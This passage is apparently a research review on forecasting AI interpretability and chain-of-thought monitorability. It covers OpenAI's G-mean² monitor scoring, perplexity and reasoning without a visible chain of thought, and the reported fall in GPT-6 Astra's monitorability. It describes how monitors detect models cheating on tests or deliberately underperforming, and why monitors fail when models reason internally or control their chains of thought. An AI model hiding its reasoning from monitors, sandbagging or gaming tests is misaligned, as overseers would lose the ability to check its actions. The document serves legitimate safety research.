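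In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained language models to match brain recordings less well while trying to preserve their ability to model language. These models did worse on tests of linguistic skill than comparison models that kept their match to the brain. This suggests that some brain-like features are useful for language, but it doesn't show that models keep gaining such features as they improve beyond human skill.

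Critics of the hypothesis question how researchers measure convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between performance and similarity appears on only one measure, which counts how many nearest neighbours two models share. Two models can score well on that measure while organizing most concepts differently. For example, both might place "dog" closest to "wolf" and "fox" but disagree about whether it is closer to "car" or "tree".

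Another concern is chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the original evidence on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) infers from this that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious, because there are more possible accidental correlations to find. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations are aligned, but rejects the idea that they are converging on reality. It argues that a model's representations can't converge on the probabilities of events in the world, because those probabilities aren't a representation.

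Even if models converge, they may not converge on human concepts. In Fel and colleagues' study, people mostly marked parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while networks relied more on the surroundings. Two networks that both rely on backgrounds can be very similar to each other and unlike people. So Huh and colleagues could be right that models are becoming more like each other, even if they are also becoming less like people.

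### Human and alien concepts in chess

Chess makes it unusually easy to compare programs with people, because ratings put both on the same scale. The best-studied program is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), by McGrath and colleagues, used probes to track this one program through training. Probes are simple formulas meant to predict a human concept, such as a threat to the king, from a network's internal activity.

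Many human concepts became predictable during a fairly short period of training, around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed quickly. Many were still predictable at the end of training, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and was never rewarded for human-like play. So a network can become superhuman and still keep many of the concepts that people use.

Probes have two limitations as a test of Olah's curve. A probe can find a concept that the program represents but doesn't use to choose moves. A probe for human concepts also can't detect alien ones, so it could give a high score to a network whose most important concepts are all unfamiliar.

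A later study suggests that human and unfamiliar concepts can exist in different parts of one network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. In early layers, probes identified human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In deeper layers, which contribute more to the model's strong play, accuracy fell to 50–65%. The study compares layers within one model, not models of different skill, so it isn't evidence of a peak near human level. However, a single interpretability score for the model would depend heavily on which layers researchers examined.

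Chess programs that imitate people allow a more direct test, because researchers can change the human rating a program imitates without changing its network. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses 172 concepts to study one such program, Maia-2, at different skill settings. In 93.6% of a set of positions where weaker play goes wrong, the program handled at least one of these concepts badly at lower settings and correctly at higher ones. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) found that a related program, Maia-3, relies on deeper layers at higher settings, much as stronger human players plan further ahead. Both studies measure capability by human rating, so it is clear where human skill falls on the scale. But the programs imitate human play, so they can't show what happens beyond human skill.

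In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that were absent from human play but still learnable. Four top grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. Afterwards, all four were better at choosing moves in such positions.

An "alien" concept could be one that people don't have or one that they can't understand. The grandmasters' improvement suggests that people can learn some concepts that were missing from centuries of human chess. For such concepts, similarity to human concepts is a poor measure of interpretability. People could come to understand much of a network full of them, even though its concepts would be very unlike a person's.

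Schut and colleagues selected concepts that were teachable, so nobody knows how many of AlphaZero's other unfamiliar concepts people would fail to learn. The students were four of the world's best chess players, and an ordinary player might have learned nothing from the same positions. As models move further beyond human skill, fewer people may be good enough to learn their concepts.

Better play also doesn't prove that the grandmasters understood the concepts. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing understanding more directly by asking a person to predict whether a concept applies to a new position. Someone could find stronger moves after studying examples and still fail this test, perhaps because the practice improved their general feel for such positions.

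All this fits Olah's original wording, since Olah expected alien concepts to take more effort to understand but still be understandable. Researchers could measure that effort directly by taking concepts from chess programs at several ratings above the best human, giving the same grandmasters equal time to study each set, and testing how well they recognize the concepts in new positions. If the grandmasters' scores fell as the programs' ratings rose, the downward slope would be real even for expert learners. If the scores stayed level, the stronger programs' concepts would be less familiar but no harder to learn.

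## Which measure best predicts whether written reasoning stays informative?

The best predictor is probably no-CoT capability, which is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. Pretraining loss comes second, mainly because it predicts no-CoT capability. A general capability score is less useful, because developers can raise it in ways that make a model's written reasoning either easier or harder to monitor.

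### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the first one's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarizes the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 evaluations of three kinds:

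- In intervention evaluations, researchers change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and see whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs certain theorems. The monitor has to tell which route the model took.
- In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor predicts something measurable about the output, such as whether the model's code cheats on its tests.

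A monitor could catch every real case by flagging everything, so the score also has to penalize false alarms. OpenAI uses

G-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the monitor flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of other cases that it does not flag. The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which OpenAI squares. A monitor that flags 80% of the real cases and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags at random scores at most 0.25 on average.

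Some researchers report the plain geometric mean, which would be 0.85 in the first example. The plain and squared versions rank models identically on a single evaluation, but can rank them differently when scores are averaged across evaluations. Suppose model A has plain scores of 0.9 and 0.3 on two evaluations, and model B has 0.65 on both. B has the higher plain average, 0.65 against 0.60, but A has the higher average after squaring, 0.45 against 0.42.

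Written reasoning is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's computation. Monitorability is a looser requirement. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning isn't completely faithful, but a monitor able to supply the missing fact can still follow it.

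The score depends on the monitor as well as the model being monitored. When OpenAI had different monitors read the reasoning of GPT-5 Thinking, larger and more capable monitors generally did better. Switching to a better monitor every year would distort the trend, as switching scorers would for automated interpretability scores.

### Thinking time, reinforcement learning and size

OpenAI found that models are more monitorable when they think for longer. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used a hint, also helped, especially when the model had thought only briefly. Longer thinking usually raises benchmark scores too, so monitorability and benchmark scores would tend to rise together when a model gets more time to think.

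Reinforcement learning made little difference to monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs. The score rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI warns that two runs are not much evidence and that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability.

One evaluation did seem to show a fall late in a run. It tested whether a monitor could tell when a model was deliberately underperforming. Guan and colleagues later found that the fall was an artifact of how OpenAI chose which problems to count. For each problem, researchers sample 30 answers with the intervention and 30 without, then estimate its effect as

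effect = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ and p₀ are the rates of the behaviour with and without the intervention. OpenAI had originally kept every problem with a positive estimate. But if an intervention does nothing, about half of the estimates come out positive by chance. Late in the run, the model had mostly stopped underperforming, so the monitor lost marks for missing behaviour that hadn't occurred.

Guan and colleagues now use 18 of every 30 samples to decide whether the effect is large enough to count, and the other 12 to calculate the score. Under this rule, too few problems remain from about step 600 onwards to report a score. The correction matters for all trends in monitorability, because without it a model that misbehaves less can look harder to monitor.

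To study pretraining size, OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then trained each with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems. The researchers ran every model with several amounts of thinking time and compared models with equal capability, measured by average pass rate on GPQA Diamond, competition mathematics and competitive programming.

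OpenAI had reason to expect larger models to be less monitorable at the same capability, because a larger network does more computation for each token it writes and so can do more of its reasoning internally. The results broadly matched this expectation. In general, OpenAI could replace a large model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned for longer, and get similar capability with better monitorability. The smaller model takes more computation to run and may be slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The effect of size is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was far from the trend.

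Two models with the same benchmark score can differ in monitorability if one reached that score through size and the other through longer thinking. A capability index has the same weakness when it combines scores from models that think for different lengths of time.

### Do larger models depend less on what they write?

In an early study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased them, then checked whether the final answers changed. If the answer stays the same whatever the chain contains, the model probably didn't need the chain. By this standard, larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most of the tasks.

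A follow-up by Bentham and colleagues in 2024 raised doubts about the measure, as Xin (2026) recounts in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* Models can favour particular options in multiple-choice questions, and a model that nearly always picks option A will give the same answer with or without its chain of thought. Once Bentham and colleagues corrected for this, small models looked much more faithful. The corrected measure also correlated strongly with accuracy (R² of 0.74), so it may partly measure capability.

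Xin's experiment found the opposite trend to Lanham's, using a task that models could hardly do without writing out the steps. Four lettered boxes change places in a series of swaps, and the model writes down the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the model relies on what it has written, its final answer should follow from the wrong arrangement. The table shows results for five post-trained Qwen3 models. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

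| Parameters | Follows the altered step | Right without writing, 2 swaps | Right without writing, 4 or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| 1.7B | 85% | 23% | 5% |
| 4B | 91% | 46% | 5% |
| 8B | 94% | 45% | 5% |
| 14B | 100% | 58% | 4% |

Across 25 models from four families, models' reliance on their written steps correlated strongly with how accurately they wrote them (0.99). Part of this correlation is automatic, because a model that can't keep track of the boxes can't work out the right conclusion from an altered arrangement. Xin therefore looked separately at problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. Reliance still increased with size among the 12 more capable models (rank correlation 0.80). Post-training made almost no difference in models with at least 4 billion parameters.

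The last two columns help explain why the two studies disagree. As Qwen3 models grow, they get better at solving two swaps without writing anything, but even the largest can only guess at four. Writing therefore becomes less necessary on the easier task while remaining essential on the harder one. Lanham and colleagues probably used many tasks that larger models could already do without a chain of thought. To predict whether a model needs to write, we have to compare the task's difficulty with the model's no-CoT capability, which parameter count doesn't measure.

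Xin's models had at most 14 billion parameters. The prompt included three worked examples with every step written out, so the experiment can't show how much a model writes when it is free to choose. A model can also rely on its written steps without mentioning everything that influenced its answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested whether models reveal such influences and found no benefit from size. They gave Qwen3 models multiple-choice questions with cues that might sway the answer, and a monitor tried to tell from the reasoning whether a cue had done so. The plain geometric mean was 35% for both the 4-billion-parameter model and the 235-billion-parameter one.

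Xin also cites MonitorBench, a set of tests on which more capable models tend to be less monitorable. Models are more monitorable on these tests when the facts that decide the answer shape the intermediate reasoning, not only the final answer.

### How perplexity affects unwritten reasoning

In a November 2026 OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues found that lower base-model perplexity and some architectural changes improve models' reasoning without a chain of thought. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase "CoT controllability", which is how far a model can control what its chain of thought looks like. They write that the two results together indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

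The link with perplexity makes sense because, in pretraining, a model has to predict each token of an existing text without first writing any notes. If the text is "17 × 23 = 391", a network that can do the multiplication internally will give 391 a higher probability and have a lower loss. Anything else a network can work out before it writes the next token also lowers perplexity if it improves the prediction. Knowing more facts can lower perplexity too, so it isn't a pure measure of reasoning.

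Written reasoning can become less informative when a model can do more steps before it needs to write down a result, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a problem takes n steps that have to happen in order, and a model can do s of them at a time. It must write at least n/s (rounded up) minus 1 intermediate results. For a 12-step problem, a model that can do 2 steps at a time must write at least 5 intermediate results, one that can do 4 needs to write only 2, and one that can do all 12 doesn't have to write any. An observer therefore has less to read from the models that can do more steps at a time.

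This is only a minimum, and models may write far more. The minimum also rises with the difficulty of the problem. The model that can do 4 steps at a time must write at least 14 intermediate results for a 60-step problem. If people give more capable models harder work, the reasoning on that work could stay informative even as no-CoT capability improves. But the fact an observer most wants to know, such as whether the model relied on a hint, may take only a step or two to work out, so the length of a chain of thought is a poor guide to whether it contains that fact.

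draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compiled further evidence in December. It reports a strong correlation between base models' perplexity and the no-CoT capability of the models that developers later make from them. This weakens Kaplan's objection about post-training, at least for this purpose, because loss can apparently still predict how well the finished model reasons without writing. draganover wants all leading developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

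None of this directly shows that lower perplexity reduces monitorability. No-CoT capability and CoT controllability are proxies that Pachocki and colleagues call imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning, and a model that can control its chain of thought may not do so in ordinary use.

Two strong links in a chain can also add up to a weak one. If perplexity has a correlation of strength r₁ with no-CoT capability, and no-CoT capability has one of strength r₂ with monitorability, the correlation between perplexity and monitorability could be as weak as

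r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

With both correlations at 0.9, this gives 0.62, so perplexity would still be a useful predictor. With both at 0.7, it gives −0.02, so perplexity might not predict monitorability at all. Plotting the monitorability score directly against perplexity for many models, with the same monitor and similar thinking time, would remove this uncertainty.

### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

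OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card describes a substantial decrease, with lower scores than Sol "across most output token lengths". Models that write less are usually less monitorable, but Astra scored lower even when the two models wrote similar amounts, so shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

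Better behaviour could also explain the lower scores, given the artifact that Guan and colleagues found. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, which leaves less misbehaviour for a monitor to detect. But OpenAI had adopted the stricter rule for counting problems months earlier, and it treats the fall in scores as real. The process evaluations would be a useful check, since they can test whether a monitor identifies which theorem a model used, even if the model never misbehaves.

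People disagree about what caused the fall. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* recounts a report by The Information that OpenAI had partly developed Astra with recurrent depth, in which internal activity passes through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that OpenAI had used the technique. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the fall to models becoming more intelligent rather than to changes in architecture. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, another LessWrong post, attributes only part of it to capability.

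The November study, which Korbak co-authored, found that lower perplexity and some architectural changes can each improve reasoning without a chain of thought, so either could have contributed.

If architecture matters, researchers may need a measure that reflects it directly. One candidate is opaque serial depth, a concept from a Google DeepMind paper. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, turns the concept into a specific measure and describes it as a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words. The measure is the length of the longest path through the model's computation that doesn't pass through something readable, such as a written token. In an ordinary transformer with 60 layers, that path is about 60 layers long. If the network runs those layers four times for each token, the path is about 240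 layers long, with the same number of parameters.

The table shows what each measure would have predicted about Astra.

| Measure | Prediction for Astra's monitorability |
|---|---|
| Parameter count | A fall if Astra is larger than Sol, but no effect from repeated layers |
| Training compute | A fall if the extra compute went into pretraining, little change if it went into reinforcement learning |
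| Pretraining loss | A fall if Astra's base model predicts text better |
| Capability index or time horizon | Unclear, because thinking time and pretraining size have opposite effects |
| No-CoT capability | A fall if Astra can do more without writing, whatever the reason |
| Opaque serial depth | A fall only if the architecture changed |

The timing also favours loss over a capability index. In December 2025, after the long period in which its loss had barely changed, OpenAI still found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable. Astra came out in September 2026, months after the loss had begun to fall much faster while capability indexes stayed on trend. Of the two measures, only loss gave any particular reason to expect a change in monitorability that year.

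This is only one break in one company's record, and a new architecture introduced in 2026 would also fit the dates. Evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that the problem isn't limited to its own evaluations. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe testing leading models before release and finding that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

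Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by fitting a line that relates perplexity to no-CoT capability in models with ordinary architectures, leaving Astra out so that it doesn't pull the line towards itself. If Astra then lay on the line, its lower perplexity would be enough to explain its no-CoT capability. If it lay well above the line, something else, such as its architecture, must have helped. draganover argues that architecture can improve no-CoT capability beyond what perplexity predicts, citing Astra's reported use of repeated layers.

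Even that test could understate the role of architecture. Repeating layers might also help a network predict text, in which case part of the architecture's effect would look like ordinary progress in perplexity. Korbak's explanation and the architectural one would then both be partly right. No-CoT capability should reflect both kinds of change, which is an advantage here. But as with an index score, researchers can measure it only once they have a model to test.

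### Training for monitorability

Any of these relationships could change if developers train models to write more informative reasoning. In Hase and Potts's experiment, the smaller and larger Qwen3 models both had a geometric mean of 35% before extra training meant to improve faithfulness. The training raised it to 61% for the smaller model and 70% for the larger one.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes another method, which rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. The method needs no monitor and no labelled examples of bad behaviour. Bakker and Anwar first tested it on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. In models without that earlier training, the method made monitors better at predicting unsafe responses.

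Two models with equal no-CoT capability could therefore differ in monitorability because only one developer used such a method. Researchers would need to know how each model was trained before plotting both on one curve. Regulators, at least, may soon have more of the necessary data. Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that under the European Union's code of practice, developers file this information with the EU's AI Office.

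## How far can these curves forecast future transparency?

A forecast of transparency needs two estimates: how fast models are becoming more capable, and how much transparency changes as they do. If T is a transparency score, c is a capability measure and t is time, then

dT/dt = (dT/dc) × (dc/dt)

Here dc/dt is the capability trend (capability gained per year), and dT/dc is the transparency slope (the change in the score per unit of capability).

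In an invented example, a developer's current model scores 0.72 on OpenAI's monitorability scale, and the score falls by 0.02 for each 0.01 drop in pretraining loss. The developer won't accept a score below 0.60. The score would reach that limit after falling another 0.12, when pretraining loss is 0.06 lower than today.

OpenAI's real losses suggest two very different dates for reaching the threshold. As Cotra and Denain found for METR, the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The threshold is 2.7 years away at the old rate and less than five months away at the new one.

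The transparency slope is also uncertain, so the table shows the time left if the true slope is half the estimate, equal to it, or twice the estimate.

| Score lost per 0.01 of loss | Distance to threshold | Time at the old rate | Time at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 5.5 years | 9 months |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 2.7 years | 4.6 months |
| 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.4 years | 2.3 months |

The longest time is 28 times the shortest because the capability trend is uncertain by a factor of seven and the slope by a factor of four. If the slope might be zero or have the opposite sign, the developer can't be sure that the score will ever reach the threshold, even if they know the capability trend exactly.

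Some errors in measuring loss cancel out. If OpenAI's test text doubles the apparent size of every improvement in loss, the measured capability trend is twice as steep as it should be, but the measured transparency slope is half as steep, so their product is still right. This works only if the forecaster uses the same loss figures for both estimates and the exaggeration is constant. If newer models learn from more code, as Ord worries, the exaggeration would not be constant. The capability trend for 2026 would be too steep, while a transparency slope fitted to older models would stay the same.

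### Will OpenAI's new rate last?

The steeper trend covers only about nine months, and OpenAI measured it on a small amount of held-out code. Random errors matter more over a short period. Suppose the loss at each end of a trend could be wrong by 0.01. At worst, that changes a slope measured over four years by 0.005 a year and one measured over nine months by 0.027 a year. The old rate would lie between 0.017 and 0.027 and the new one between 0.129 and 0.183. Even then, progress would have sped up almost fivefold, though the date of the threshold would change. Techkoll reports that METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

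A real acceleration can still be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, a page of comments on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw considers it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before Spud. Once OpenAI solved that problem, it could apply the accumulated research and its spare computing capacity in a few quick steps. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", but doesn't claim that it is definitely correct.

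If gw is right, the old rate is too low because it covers the stall, and the new rate is too high because it covers the recovery, so an average over both periods would be a better guide. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 0.76 for the model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics in 2026. That is a drop of 0.15 in roughly three and a half years, or 0.043 a year. At that rate, the invented threshold would be 1.4 years away.

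Anthropic's losses give this explanation some support. METR thinks they also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll suggests this may be because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, so Anthropic had less to catch up on. Even if the faster progress in 2026 was a catch-up, progress could speed up again, and OpenAI thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

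Capability indexes, including METR's own, have no matching break in early 2026. Progress on Anthropic's internal index did speed up, but earlier and by less. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR was uncertain about the cause.

Combining companies' models in one trend can make such breaks harder to understand. On Epoch AI's index, the trend for the best models became about twice as steep in mid-to-late 2024. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, that this was an acceleration in OpenAI's models, which led for a while. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025 and then took the lead, so each company had sped up once. nostalgebraist suggests that both breaks came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted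 later. If so, the second break is no reason to expect a third at the same company.

A forecast depends on the curve's shape as well as its current slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. The researchers fitted each shape to early models, checked its predictions for later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

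Progress had sped up on three of four capability measures. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, but several accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. A single straight line fitted the fourth measure, which was based on a benchmark that gives models no external tools and five attempts to submit working code.

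Epoch AI's main test covered forecasts only six months ahead, and its longest covered only a year. The invented threshold would arrive within six months at OpenAI's new rate, but would take more than two and a half years at the old rate. A forecast over several years therefore relies on the curve's shape well beyond the range Epoch AI tested.

### Why the transparency slope may reverse

Even a perfect forecast of capability wouldn't be enough if the transparency curve turns at some point beyond the models that researchers have tested. Such turns happen in other measurements of language models. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks that larger language models do worse. McKenzie (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describes 11 of them and four likely causes:

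- The model repeats a text it has memorized instead of following the instructions in the prompt.
- The model imitates undesirable patterns in its training data.
- The task contains an easier, distracting task, which the model does instead.
- The worked examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the hindsight neglect task, which is an example of the last cause. Suppose someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20, and happens to win. The model has to decide whether the bet was worth taking. It wasn't, because the person would lose $88 on average. But in all the worked examples, the good bets win and the bad ones lose, so a model that learns from them to check only whether the person won will get this question wrong.

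*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the contest's tasks on larger models. On 6 of the 11, performance fell with size and then rose again. With a single demonstration in the prompt, every task became U-shaped or flat, and when models also wrote out their reasoning, many of the U-shaped trends became steady improvements.

A simple hypothetical example shows how such a reversal can arise. On each question, a model answers correctly if it can do the real task. If it can't, it may do the distracting task and answer incorrectly, or guess between two options.

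| Model | Can do the real task | Misled when it can't | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 10% | 80% | 19% |
| Large | 90% | 100% | 90% |

The medium model gets 10% of the questions right by doing the real task. It guesses on another 18% and gets half of those right, so its total accuracy is 19%. A line through the accuracies of the small and medium models predicts that the large one will do even worse. The recovery can't be predicted from these accuracy figures alone, but a separate test of the real task would have shown that the medium model was starting to learn it.

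Olah's curve also combines two processes. As models become more capable, their confused concepts become clearer, but clear concepts eventually become alien to humans. A single interpretability score could keep rising until the second process outweighs the first. A researcher who measures clarity and familiarity separately might see the second process begin before then.

McKenzie also reports tasks with an inverted-U trend, where performance improves with size and then declines, and concludes that scaling trends are less reliable for predicting larger models than people had thought. But a decline doesn't have to reverse. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 benchmark problems on which larger models, including Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters, did worse than smaller ones from the same family. The paper probably overstates the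 average decline, because it includes only the problems where larger models did worse, and some of those would have shown a decline by chance.

Thinking time can have similar effects. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) introduces tasks on which models become less accurate when they reason for longer. A forecast that assumes longer thinking always makes a model more capable could therefore get the direction of the capability trend wrong on some tasks.

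### What can a curve with a bend predict?

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a formula for trends that change direction or speed. With one bend, it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the quantity to predict, and x is a measure of scale such as training compute. The curve bends at x = d, and f sets how gradual the bend is. If a is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the slope is −c₀ well before the bend and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. For example, if c₀ = 0.2 and c₁ = −0.5, the slope changes from −0.2 to +0.3, so y falls at first and then rises.

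The formula can reproduce double descent and the sudden improvements that models show on some arithmetic tasks. The paper reports that it extrapolates considerably more accurately than earlier formulas. But it can forecast a bend only if the data already contain some sign of it. For example, suppose a is zero, c₁ is 1 and the largest model tested is halfway to the bend, so x/d is 0.5. A gradual bend (f = 1) has already lowered y by a third compared with the original trend, while a sharp one (f = 0.1) has lowered it by about 0.01%. An interpretability score based on human judgements or a few thousand test questions is far too imprecise to reveal a change that small.

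A more flexible formula also needs more data. This one has six adjustable numbers, and each further bend adds three. It could fit six models almost perfectly and still be little help in predicting a seventh. Guide Labs' more detailed formula had a milder version of this problem.

Researchers can forecast transparency with some confidence when they extrapolate a short way beyond a trend that has stayed regular over a wide range, or when a gradual bend has already begun in the models they can test. Both kinds of forecast could miss a sharp turn just beyond the largest model tested.

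### How do better tools change the forecast?

Interpretability depends on people's tools as well as on models, and the tools are changing. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms inside models. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that this had proven difficult, but that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Smith, Nanda and colleagues described a similar shift at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving more immediate problems, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

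Interpretability tools can improve noticeably within months. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in a text, but some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average.

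Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts a layer's activity into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and combines them with weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor results. In their preliminary tests, it was better at finding the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning. A researcher who switched to the J++ lens could therefore get a higher interpretability score for the same network.

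If k stands for the quality of the tools, the rate of change becomes

dT/dt = (∂T/∂c) × (dc/dt) + (∂T/∂k) × (dk/dt)

The first part is the effect of more capable models with the tools held fixed, and the second is the effect of better tools on the same models. These effects can be opposite, as in this table of invented numbers, where each entry is the percentage of a model's concepts that researchers can identify.

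| Model | 2024 tools | 2025 tools | 2026 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 50 | 60 | 71 |
| 2025 model | 42 | 52 | 63 |
| 2026 model | 34 | 44 | 55 |

Interpretability falls by 8 points a year with any one year's tools, but rises from 50 to 52 to 55 with each year's best tools. Researchers should use the fixed-tool trend to find out whether the networks themselves are getting harder to read, but a developer deciding whether its monitoring will be good enough next year needs the best-tool trend.

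The rising trend is less safe to extrapolate because it depends on tools that nobody has built yet. If tools stopped improving after 2026, the 2027 model in this example would score 47. Tool progress also depends on what researchers decide to work on, and teams at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind changed direction within about a year. More capable models may help improve the tools, since they have proved better at explaining neurons. In that case k depends partly on c, and slower capability growth could also slow tool progress.

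Researchers who change tools may also end up measuring something different. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into text might show that the model is considering whether to cheat, but not how it reached that idea. If researchers used to report how much of a circuit they could explain and now report how often such translations are correct, the two scores don't belong on one curve, even if both are called interpretability.

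### A forecasting procedure

These problems suggest a procedure that would at least expose a bad forecast early.

1. Fix the tools. Researchers should score every model with the same explainer or monitor, the same prompts and the same allowance of thinking time. When a better tool arrives, they should use it on the old models too and report the results as a separate curve. This is easiest with open-weight models, because a company may withdraw a commercial model before the new tool exists.

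2. Fit the trend within one family. The models should have similar architectures and training methods, and a change in either should be marked on the graph. It is worth fitting several simple curves, because a straight line and a gentle bend can match the tested models equally well and give very different forecasts.

3. Predict a larger model's score before testing it. Researchers could follow Epoch AI's method but order the models by capability instead of date, starting with four or five small ones. They should publish a range as well as a single prediction, and compare its accuracy with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the new model will score the same as the last one.

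4. Repeat the forecast with a second capability measure. Agreement counts for more if the two could easily have disagreed. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon are a weak pair, because their evidence of acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Loss and a capability index are a better pair, since one describes the base model and the other the finished model.

5. Report any disagreement. Averaging two forecasts can produce a date that neither measure supports.

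In the example at the start, suppose the monitorability score also falls by 0.012 for each point on Epoch AI's index. A further fall of 0.12 then corresponds to 10 index points, or about 7 months of progress at 16.6 points a year, which Ivanov cites as Epoch AI's trend for the best models. The forecast based on loss was less than five months at the new rate of progress and 2.7 years at the old one. A developer planning its safety work should see all three figures and the assumption behind each. The November 2026 study that connected perplexity with unwritten reasoning is one reason to take the loss forecast seriously, but it doesn't show which rate of progress will continue.

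Testing the next model may not show which measure is better. If its loss improves by 0.03 and its index by 3 points, the forecast from loss is a score of 0.66 and the forecast from the index is 0.68. Ordinary variation between tests could hide that difference. Testing a pair of models like GPT-4o and o1, with equal losses but index scores about 14 points apart, would be much more useful. If the first scored 0.72, the forecast for the second would also be 0.72 from loss, but about 0.55 from the index.
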